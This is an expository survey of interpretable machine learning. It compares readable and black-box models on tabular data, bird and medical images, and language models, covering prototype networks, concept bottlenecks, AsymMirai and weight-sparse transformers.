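In TabArena's results, the order of methods changes a lot from one data set to another. In 2025 an Explainable Boosting Machine was the best entry on two of the 51 data sets, though its average rank was about 20th.

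The rank of linear models varies even more across data sets. On BeyondArena, a newer leaderboard with 142 data sets and no additive models, linear models and random forests have almost the same average rank in classification, about 29th out of 41. But the harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives extra weight to top places, is much better for linear models (17) than for random forests (22). Linear models therefore come near the top more often, and must also come near the bottom more often to have a similar average.

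Black boxes clearly predict better on some kinds of data. Obster studied bicycle traffic in four cities and found that the more interpretable methods tended to predict less well. In the worst case, the loss in accuracy has no useful limit. For example, on parity over three features, an Explainable Boosting Machine limited to pairwise terms can do no better than guessing, while a deep enough tree could be right every time. Such extreme cases are probably rare in real tables, but partial versions may explain many of the losses.

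### The FICO challenge

Lenders are among the users most often told that accuracy requires a black box. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still says that better performance often comes at the expense of interpretability. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, ran a contest with several universities and Google that seemed to start from the same assumption. Contestants received anonymous credit histories for about 10,000 people who had applied for loans against their homes, and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on repayments. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, recall that the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked.

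Rudin's team at Duke University entered an interpretable model instead. It sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit enquiries. An additive model turned each group into a risk score, and a second additive model combined the ten scores into an overall risk. Applicants could use an interactive display to see how each part of their history affected the result.

Models of all kinds classify roughly 70 to 75% of these applicants correctly. The Duke team reported that its model was as accurate as neural networks, so a black box was unnecessary on this data set. Every method still gets about a quarter of the predictions wrong, which suggests that the problem is noisy, and according to the Rashomon argument, simple models should do well on noisy problems.

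The Duke entry did not win. Rudin and Radin say that the organisers decided after the deadline not to let the judges use any interactive displays, so the judges never tried the model as its designers intended. FICO did its own evaluation and gave the Duke team a recognition award. The first prize went to a team from IBM Research whose entry was built on short, readable rules rather than a black box.

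The contest shows that people can assume a black box is necessary without checking, but not how often that assumption is wrong. The contest's credit data is now one of TabArena's 51 data sets. On most of the others, the best interpretable model is probably somewhat less accurate than the best black box.

### Fixed tables and real projects

These results contradict a strong reading of Rudin's position, in which interpretable models give up no accuracy. On fixed tables, the best-known additive model is slightly less accurate on average than well-tuned boosted trees and clearly less accurate than the newest pretrained networks. The Rashomon argument suggests that a more accurate interpretable model might exist for many of those tables, but people can use it only if their software finds it.

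Her actual claim is harder to test because it concerns the whole process of working with data. A benchmark gives every method the same table and measures the error. Nobody reads the models, checks where the data came from or corrects errors in the table. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not create new features from the existing columns, and that doing so could change the ranking.

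A readable model can reveal problems in the data, as in the pneumonia and manhole projects, and correcting them can improve accuracy. If the corrections reduced the model's error by 10%, they would more than make up for the difference of about 4% between the Explainable Boosting Machine and LightGBM, but not for the roughly 14% difference from TabPFN-3.5.

A good reply to this argument is that a team could use an additive model to find the faults, correct the table and then train a black box on it. The black box would benefit from the cleaner data and keep its own advantage. This works for faults that the additive model reveals, but the black box may also learn others that involve several features at once. The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural network because of such unknown faults.

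The benefit of reading a model also has no benchmark like TabArena, which measures accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from individual projects, often described by people who favour readable models. A fair test would give similar teams the same raw records, restrict half of them to interpretable models, and compare the final predictions on carefully checked cases.

### Proposals to require interpretable models

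In her 2018 paper, Rudin suggests a possible legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The stronger rule would probably have excluded COMPAS in Broward County, where a three-feature rule list was equally accurate.

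The main objection is that the condition is hard to enforce. Failing to find an interpretable model that performs equally well doesn't prove that none exists, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to search hard. Rudin acknowledges that companies also profit from keeping their models secret. If competitors can copy a readable model as soon as it is published, fewer companies may pay to develop one.

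The rule would also need to define "the same level of performance." A regulator that allowed a difference of 0.005 in AUC might require an additive model in place of boosted trees but permit a pretrained network, which is even harder to interpret. The rule's effect could then change each time a new network came out.

The weaker version avoids most of these problems, because courts or hospitals could see the difference and decide whether it matters. But it would have to specify which interpretable methods a company must try and how well it must tune them. On TabArena, an untuned linear model scores 861 and a tuned Explainable Boosting Machine scores 1,254, so a company that reported only the linear model would make its black box look far more necessary than it is.

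## Image models that reason by prototypes or named concepts

A pixel means little by itself, so using fewer pixels does not make an image model readable. The model has to base its predictions on something larger. People identify birds by comparing parts ("that head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's"), as prototype networks do, or by naming properties ("red cap, striped back"), as concept bottlenecks do. Both start with an ordinary neural network that converts the pixels into more useful numbers, and people can read only the steps after that.

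### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, turns 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors. Each vector is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one patch of the picture, although pixels outside the patch also influence it.
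2. The model measures the distance d between each of these 49 vectors and each prototype, which is a stored vector of the same length. It converts the distance to a similarity with the formula log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. It then converts the totals to probabilities.

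In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a stored Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. Suppose the model had only these two species and two prototypes, and each prototype had a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. Each species' total would then equal its prototype's similarity, and the clay-coloured sparrow would get a probability of 92%.

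The real model has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, so each total combines several parts of the bird. For a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity to a stored head is 6.499 and to a stored wing 4.392. Both have a weight of 1, so together they add 10.891 points to the total. The result resembles the scoring systems for tabular data, except that each line is a pair of pictures instead of a yes/no question.

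In the first of three training stages, the algorithm adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss combines the usual penalty for wrong answers with a term that pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and a term that pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no picture to go with it.

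Finally, the algorithm refits the weights. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and a penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasons such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull", which are hard for people to check.

### Accuracy compared with black boxes

In the original tests, the effect of prototypes on accuracy depended on the convolutional network. With VGG-19, an older design, ProtoPNet classified 78.0% of cropped bird photographs correctly, compared with 75.1% for the same network without prototypes. With ResNet-152, it also reached 78.0%, but the plain network reached 81.5%, which made this the largest loss among six designs. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading black box of the time, but the combined model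 has 30 prototypes per species for people to look through.

Prototype networks did much worse on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 varied classes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) closed most of that gap. It leaves a trained black box's feature extractor, the part that turns pixels into vectors, unchanged and learns a "codebook" of typical patch vectors from the extractor's output. A new final layer scores how strongly each codebook entry appears anywhere in the picture and adds up the scores with non-negative weights.

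| Data | Feature extractor | Accuracy of the black box | Accuracy of ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Cars, 196 models | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% |

The losses on ImageNet range from about 0.6 to 3 percentage points. InfoDisent, an earlier method that also leaves the extractor unchanged, lost 13 points with ResNet-50.

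However, the most accurate version of ProtoQuant uses too many prototypes for a person to read. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten entries for every class, and each class can draw on the whole codebook. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten strongest prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training under the limit raised it to 86.1%, which is 2.3 points below the black box. On this data set, the model can therefore give a short list of reasons with little loss of accuracy, but only if it has been trained under that limit.

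In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report that prototypes can even improve accuracy. OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance as perpendicular directions, five per class, and trains the feature extractor to fit them. At each place in the picture, a strong match with one prototype weakens the matches with the others, which encourages the prototypes to match different parts of the object. OPAL equalled or beat the same network without prototypes in 39 of 45 comparisons and never lost more than one point.

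The black boxes in that comparison were weak, though. The ConvNeXt-Tiny that Carretero and colleagues trained classified 84.2% of the birds correctly, while the ConvNeXt-Tiny in the ProtoQuant study classified 88.4%. OPAL classified 85.6% correctly, so its lead may reflect a badly tuned black box, as in some comparisons on tabular data. The safer reading of both papers is that prototypes lower accuracy by a few percentage points at most on these data sets, and sometimes not at all.

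### Similar vectors and similar pictures

ProtoPNet's explanation is useful only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) showed two ways this can fail.

In one experiment, researchers took correctly classified photographs of birds and altered one region so that it would match a prototype of a different body part. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the new bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the bird's actual head. The model still named the right species, but its explanation no longer made sense.

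In the other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files before training, which leaves faint traces. Compressed test photographs of these species matched the prototypes well and in sensible places. The uncompressed versions looked almost the same to people, but their similarity to the prototypes was much lower, and accuracy also fell. The network had learned to use the compression traces, but this was not visible in its explanations, which showed one head beside another.

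If most of a hospital's cancer images came from one scanner, a prototype network might match traces of the scanner while displaying a plausible piece of tissue. A pair of patches shows where the images match but not which property produced the match. Two red wings could match because of their colour, outline, feather texture or something people can't see.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after training, the kind of post-hoc step that ProtoPNet was meant to avoid. A later network called LucidPPN separates visual features within the model itself, with one branch for colour and another for shape and texture. In tests by Carretero and colleagues,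 LucidPPN was 2.7 points less accurate than the black box on birds and 5.8 points less accurate on dogs, but more accurate on cars.

Another remedy is to repair individual prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that splits a prototype in two if it matches different body parts. One prototype, for example, matched both heads and wings. After ten splits, the purity of the affected prototypes, which measures how consistently they match the same body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy.

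ProtoQuant is much more stable than ProtoPNet under small changes to a picture. In one benchmark, such changes lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%, but ProtoQuant's only from 87.9% to 86.2%. This stability addresses the stomach experiment well, but the JPEG experiment less well, because a prototype can respond steadily to something that people don't see. The 2025 survey *This looks like what?* still lists the gap between the two kinds of similarity as unresolved. It reproduces a case in which a prototype model assigned similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look unrelated to people.

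### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, each intermediate score has a name, so readers don't have to guess what two patches have in common. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A neural network first predicts a score for each concept, such as "red cap". A second model, usually linear, then predicts the label from those scores alone.

The training data must contain the right label and the right concepts for each image, and the loss has a part for each. *Concept frustration* (2026) writes it as

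total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The label loss is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. The concept loss is the squared difference between the predicted concept scores and the true values, which are 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". λ sets how much weight the concept loss gets.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a bird is a certain woodpecker and computes

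total = 4 × red cap + 2 × striped back − 4

A photograph shows a woodpecker of this species with both features, but the light is poor, and the network scores the cap at 0.2 and the back at 0.9. The total is −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%. The label loss is 1.62, the negative logarithm of that probability, and the concept loss is 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65. With λ at 1, the total loss is 2.27. Training would raise the cap score, because this reduces both losses.

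People can also correct the model's predictions without retraining it. Someone who sees the red cap in the photograph can change the cap's score from 0.2 to 1, which makes the total 1.8 and the probability 86%. People can't correct a prediction by editing a highlighted region of a saliency map.

The main practical drawback is labelling. Labelling 6,000 bird photographs for 100 concepts would require 600,000 judgements, or more than 800 hours of work at five seconds each. For medical images, the labellers would have to be doctors.

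Newer methods therefore use a language model to list the concepts and another program to find them in the images. This is cheaper but less reliable. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that the lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report".

### Concept leakage

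A concept's score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

An example shows why training encourages leakage. Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have red caps, and no other concept distinguishes them. If the network scores every red cap at 1, the label model can do no better than give each species a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. If the network instead scores the caps of species A at 1.0 and those of species B at 0.8, both scores still count as "red cap", so measured concept accuracy is perfect. But a label model that computes 50 × (score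 − 0.9) gets 5 for species A and −5 for species B, so it always assigns more than 99% probability to the correct species.

| | Scores for A and B | Average label loss | Average concept loss | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leakage | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| With leakage | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The leaky version has the lower total unless λ is above about 34. In this version, an accurate correction can also make the prediction wrong. If someone sees the red cap on a bird of species B and raises the cap's score from 0.8 to 1, the model changes its answer from B to A.

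Tests with meaningless concepts show that leakage is common. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which random words used as concepts worked about as well as real ones. This can happen when a model has very many concepts, because the label model can then use their combined scores to reconstruct most of what the feature extractor computed.

The way concepts are labelled can also make a concept's score track the species instead of the concept. De Santis and colleagues tested a method that assigns each concept to certain bird species and then looks for it only in photographs of those species. If the method marks "umbrella" as present only in photographs of cardinals, for example, the "umbrella" score will detect cardinals. With random words as the concepts, the method was nearly as accurate as the black box while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

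Other studies measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an excess of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a version that stores a whole vector for each concept. It trained each model only once, but the difference is plausible because a vector has more room for hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of the vector version, whose designers wanted to improve accuracy without losing interpretability.

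A low score on this measure can mislead. Another model in the comparison scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so little information leaks through them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that also covers information that reaches the label without passing through the concepts. Measurement is still unsettled in other ways. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own measure mostly on artificial data.

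One remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. In the example, both species would get a "yes", which would stop the leak but leave the model guessing between them again, because its earlier accuracy depended on information that the list of concepts did not contain. The better solution is to add a concept that distinguishes the species, if people can find one.

### Concepts from a trained network

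De Santis and colleagues, who work at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, look for those missing concepts in a black box that already performs well. Their method has five steps:

1. They run the training images through the black box and record the vector that its feature extractor produces for each one.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active units from a larger set. Ideally, each unit responds to one concept.
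3. They show GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, ten pictures that activate a unit strongly and ten that don't. It suggests a name for whatever the unit responds to. The name of a class is not allowed.
4. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
5. They train a new concept layer on these labels, and a sparse linear model that predicts the class from the concept scores.

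The new concept layer is needed because a unit's name is only a guess about what the unit does. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

To reduce leakage and keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts contribute to a prediction. The paper's limit is an average of five concepts, although VietNamNet reported it as a maximum. For each image and class, the researchers count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. If six concepts contribute 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest four add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the count is four. Individual predictions can use more than five concepts, and smaller contributions make up the remaining 5%.

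| Data | Black box | Average of five concepts | Mean over limits from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

These are the best results among the concept bottlenecks in the study. The strongest competitor reached only 62.2% on ImageNet with five concepts. But the method is still less accurate than its black-box counterparts, by about 3 points on birds, 4 on ImageNet and nearly 7 on skin lesions, where mistakes matter most. The black boxes also have fairly modest accuracy. The prototype version of ConvNeXt-Large reaches 82.9% on ImageNet, which is higher than both the concept bottleneck and its black box.

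Some leakage remains, so part of the accuracy in the table may come from information that the concept names don't describe. On bird images, real concepts beat random words when predictions used three to five concepts, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still do far better than chance under the stricter limit.

The explanations can still expose mistakes. The model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. A dermatologist could have made this correction by looking at the picture, if the score measured what its name suggests.

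### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mammography offers a direct comparison between a black box, Mirai, and a simpler model built from it. Mirai estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years from the four X-ray images of a routine screening, two of each breast. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes how one network encodes each image, another combines the four results, and further layers estimate risk factors and convert them to yearly risks. Mirai's developers trained it on 210,819 screenings of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

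Mirai usually predicts better than older methods, but its accuracy varies. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81 on test data from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. This index is roughly the probability that, of two women, the one who develops cancer sooner has the higher predicted risk. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of 0.63 among Mexican women. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* summarises a separate comparison, in which the five-year AUC was 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model.

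It was unclear why Mirai worked, but Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) suspected that it relied on differences between the left and right breasts. To build *AsymMirai*, they kept the part of Mirai that encodes the images and replaced the rest with a comparison of the two sides.

*VMRA-MaR* (2025), which builds on AsymMirai, explains how the left and right breasts are compared. The model flips the grid of vectors for one breast so that matching places line up, and subtracts it from the other grid. It then measures the size of the difference at each place and finds the largest. If the vectors at one place are (0.7, 0.2) on the left and (0.1, 1.0) on the right, the differences are 0.6 and −0.8, and their combined size is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which adapts the design, scores the two X-ray views separately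 and averages the scores.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. They concluded that local differences between the breasts "approximated the predictive power of Mirai". Diagnostic Imaging calls the AUCs comparable. The simpler model evidently kept most of Mirai's predictive power while retaining only its encoder, though neither description means that the two models were equally accurate.

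A radiologist who uses AsymMirai can see which part of the breast produced the score and compare the tissue there with the same part of the other breast. The radiologist also knows that the comparison picks up little of the cancer risk from factors that both breasts share, such as equally dense tissue. Mirai can use such information, which might explain some of any remaining gap in accuracy.

Donnelly and colleagues also conclude that asymmetry was key to Mirai's own reasoning. Similar predictions alone do not establish this. The conclusion is more plausible because the two models share an encoder than it would be if one were a separate imitation of the other, but the parts of Mirai that they removed may have used the same vectors differently.

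### The part that stays opaque

In all these models, people can read the last steps but not the feature extractor that comes before them.

| Model | What people can read | What they cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet and its successors | Which stored patch matched which part of the picture, and how much the match counted | Why the two patches have similar vectors |
| Concept bottleneck | The score of each concept and its weight in the prediction | How the network computed the score, and what else the score contains |
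| AsymMirai | Where the breasts differ most, and how this affects the risk | Which properties of the tissue the vectors describe |

De Santis and colleagues say that the final layer of a concept bottleneck is interpretable, but the prediction of the concepts "remains a black-box". They add that researchers have no systematic way to check whether a network learned a concept as intended or learned something that occurs alongside it. A score for "webbed feet" could depend partly on water in the background, and if most web-footed birds in the test photographs are also on water, the score will still look accurate.

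The opaque extractor also explains why the losses in accuracy are so small. ProtoQuant and the concept bottleneck by De Santis and colleagues use the black box's extractor unchanged, and AsymMirai builds on Mirai's. The extractor does most of the difficult work, such as recognising a wing at any angle or in any light. These results are good evidence that the last steps of an image classifier can be readable with little loss of accuracy. But none of the models is fully readable, so the results don't show that a fully readable model could match a black box on photographs.

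The usefulness of the partial view depends on where mistakes arise. People can find and correct a fault if the model recognises the right parts or concepts but weighs them badly. But if the fault is in the extractor, as with the JPEG traces, the explanation may look reasonable, and people can discover the problem only by testing the model on images where the hidden cue and the visible feature appear separately.

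## Language models designed to be interpretable

A model that sorts text by topic can be readable from input to output because some words, unlike pixels, have meaning on their own. That approach doesn't extend to models that write text. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make those models readable by removing most of the connections inside them, and the company Guide Labs has tried passing their predictions through named concepts.

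### Classifying text by counting words

A word-count classifier is a linear model whose features are how often each vocabulary word appears in the text. Training gives large weights to words common in one class and rare in the other. Suppose a model of film reviews gives "superb" a weight of 2 and "dull" a weight of −1.5, and every other word in a short review has a weight near zero. With a baseline of zero, a review that uses both words once scores 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability that the review is favourable.

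A list of 20,000 weights is too long to hold in mind, but each prediction uses only the weights of the words in one document. People can also sort the list by weight and look for entries that make no sense. If a director's name has a large positive weight because his films in the training data happened to be good, they can set that weight to zero, much as doctors can delete the asthma term from an additive model.

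The model ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words and get the same score, so the model must be wrong about one of them. Adding a feature for each pair of neighbouring words, such as "not bad", fixes this case. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs, and even those would miss the negation in "I can't say that the film was bad".

The accuracy gap between a word-count model and a large language model therefore depends on how often word order determines the label. An article that contains "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "midfield" is about football in almost any word order, while a sarcastic review or a contract full of exceptions is harder to classify from word counts. An organisation can measure the gap on its own documents, since a word-count model takes little computing to train. Rudin's weaker proposal would require this kind of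 comparison before anyone introduced a black box.

### Why predicting the next word is harder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model scores how well each token in its vocabulary fits as the next one, then converts the scores to probabilities.

The simplest readable language model is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. With a small vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and each has a plain meaning, such as how often a colon follows "else". Predicting from the last three tokens instead of one would require 17.6 trillion entries, about 500 times the number of tokens in the training data of the OpenAI models described below, so almost every entry would be empty. Even this larger table couldn't use an important token further back, such as a quotation mark that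 opened 50 tokens ago.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, avoid such tables by computing with a list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of layer change these lists in turn:

- Attention layers move information between tokens. Each part of the layer, called a head, gives the current token a "query" and every available token a "key" and a "value". The head copies mostly the values of tokens whose keys match the query.
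- Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time. Their neurons combine numbers from the token's list and write the results back to it.

In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron is connected to every number in the list that represents a token, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks, so people can rarely say what any one weight is for.

### Removing most of the connections

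In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

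Even these networks have too many connections to read at once, so the researchers isolated the part that performs one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a second algorithm learns which nodes it can switch off. A node is a neuron, or a channel through which a layer reads or writes one number. The algorithm switches a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training data.

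The second algorithm minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for every node it keeps, much as GOSDT penalises leaves. The researchers usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The nodes and connections that remain form a circuit. On average, circuits from the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model with the same overall loss.

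The clearest example closes a quotation. A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same is true of single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it looks for an opening mark.
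3. The head copies the type of the mark to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

As an invented example, suppose the match between key and query is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the match, so the opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head's output is 0.95 when the opening mark is double, which favours a double mark, and −0.95 when it is single, which favours a single mark.

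Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list grows. If a nested list has two opening brackets in its first ten tokens, the average is 0.2 at that point. After 40 tokens it has fallen to 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a flat list of ten tokens.

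Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, even with all its nodes switched on. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make the model treat a flat list as nested. These successful predictions are better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

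The researchers closely examined circuits for only three of the 20 tasks. They chose these three because the circuits seemed simple. Each took about a day, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. They were confident about the quotation circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit. For the third task, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could follow the two main steps but did not fully separate the circuit into understandable parts.

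### What sparse connections cost

In a network of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training can place those weights among more possible connections.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their larger, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If that ratio held for a dense model that cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

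Better software could reduce the slowdown from scattered zeros but probably not remove it. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and the zeros break up those blocks. On the H100, a common chip for training AI, the units for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce an interpretable model as capable as the leading models. They suggest that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a limit that better chips would not remove.

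Sparse models can also help explain dense ones, a use that requires less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other closing mark. These results are preliminary, and the method is a form of post-hoc explanation, because the sparse model is a separate imitation whose agreement with the dense model has to be checked.

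### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit can perform a task even if the full model doesn't use it for that task. Gao and colleagues checked for this by freezing nodes. Performance held when they froze every node outside the circuit, but was severely damaged when they froze only the nodes inside it.

They acknowledge that these tests are not conclusive. A stricter test would give each supposedly irrelevant node the values it takes on other text, instead of its average. Their early results suggested that this test was much harder to pass. Another requirement is that if a node means "inside a string", any value it normally takes inside a string should work equally well. Only some circuits meet this requirement.

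A 2026 replication gave more reason for doubt. It trained small sparse models on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, though the advantage was weaker on the third. But the same procedure also found a circuit for the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the story needed "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

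Nothing in the full model's training would have taught it the nonsense rule. Switching off most of a network changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, so a pruning algorithm that chooses which nodes to switch off can create behaviour the network did not have. In some of the circuits, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The most serious problem appeared on new sentences. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Tom was at the shop, Anna urged…" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could produce the correct pronoun by using the first person's sex or the opposite of the second person's.

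| Sentence | Right answer | Rule based on the first person | Rule based on the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, then Anna | him | him | him |
| Tom, then Peter | him | him | her |

On sentences of the second kind, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied mainly on the second person. But many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. Repeating the pruning with a different random start could produce a circuit that behaved completely differently on these sentences.

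These results are stronger evidence against the pruning algorithm than against sparse training. The replication mostly froze nodes at zero instead of at their average because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though a simple pronoun task would then need around 100 nodes. The replication also did not test the circuits for Python, and the bracket circuit is still supported by the mistakes it predicted in the full model.

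A better test would switch off many subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, including those chosen to do the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working every time, while one that happens to work with only one particular combination switched off should fail the test.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids task-specific pruning by studying one weight at a time. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the procedure tests the description on text that the language model did not see. The descriptions passed for 17 to 35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in two dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to understand. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no description that passed, and describing when each weight matters does not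 explain how thousands of them work together.

### How Steerling-8B uses named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with about eight billion parameters. Its transformer is dense, and only the last step is readable. Much like the concept bottlenecks for images, the model expresses the transformer's output as a combination of concepts before it scores the next words. Most of the concepts are topics, such as "state elections", but some are features of style, such as a formal tone.

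*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs used other models to label more text than people could label by hand. A language model suggested tags for 44 million short passages. A program then grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and a smaller model labelled the 11 billion passages in the training data.

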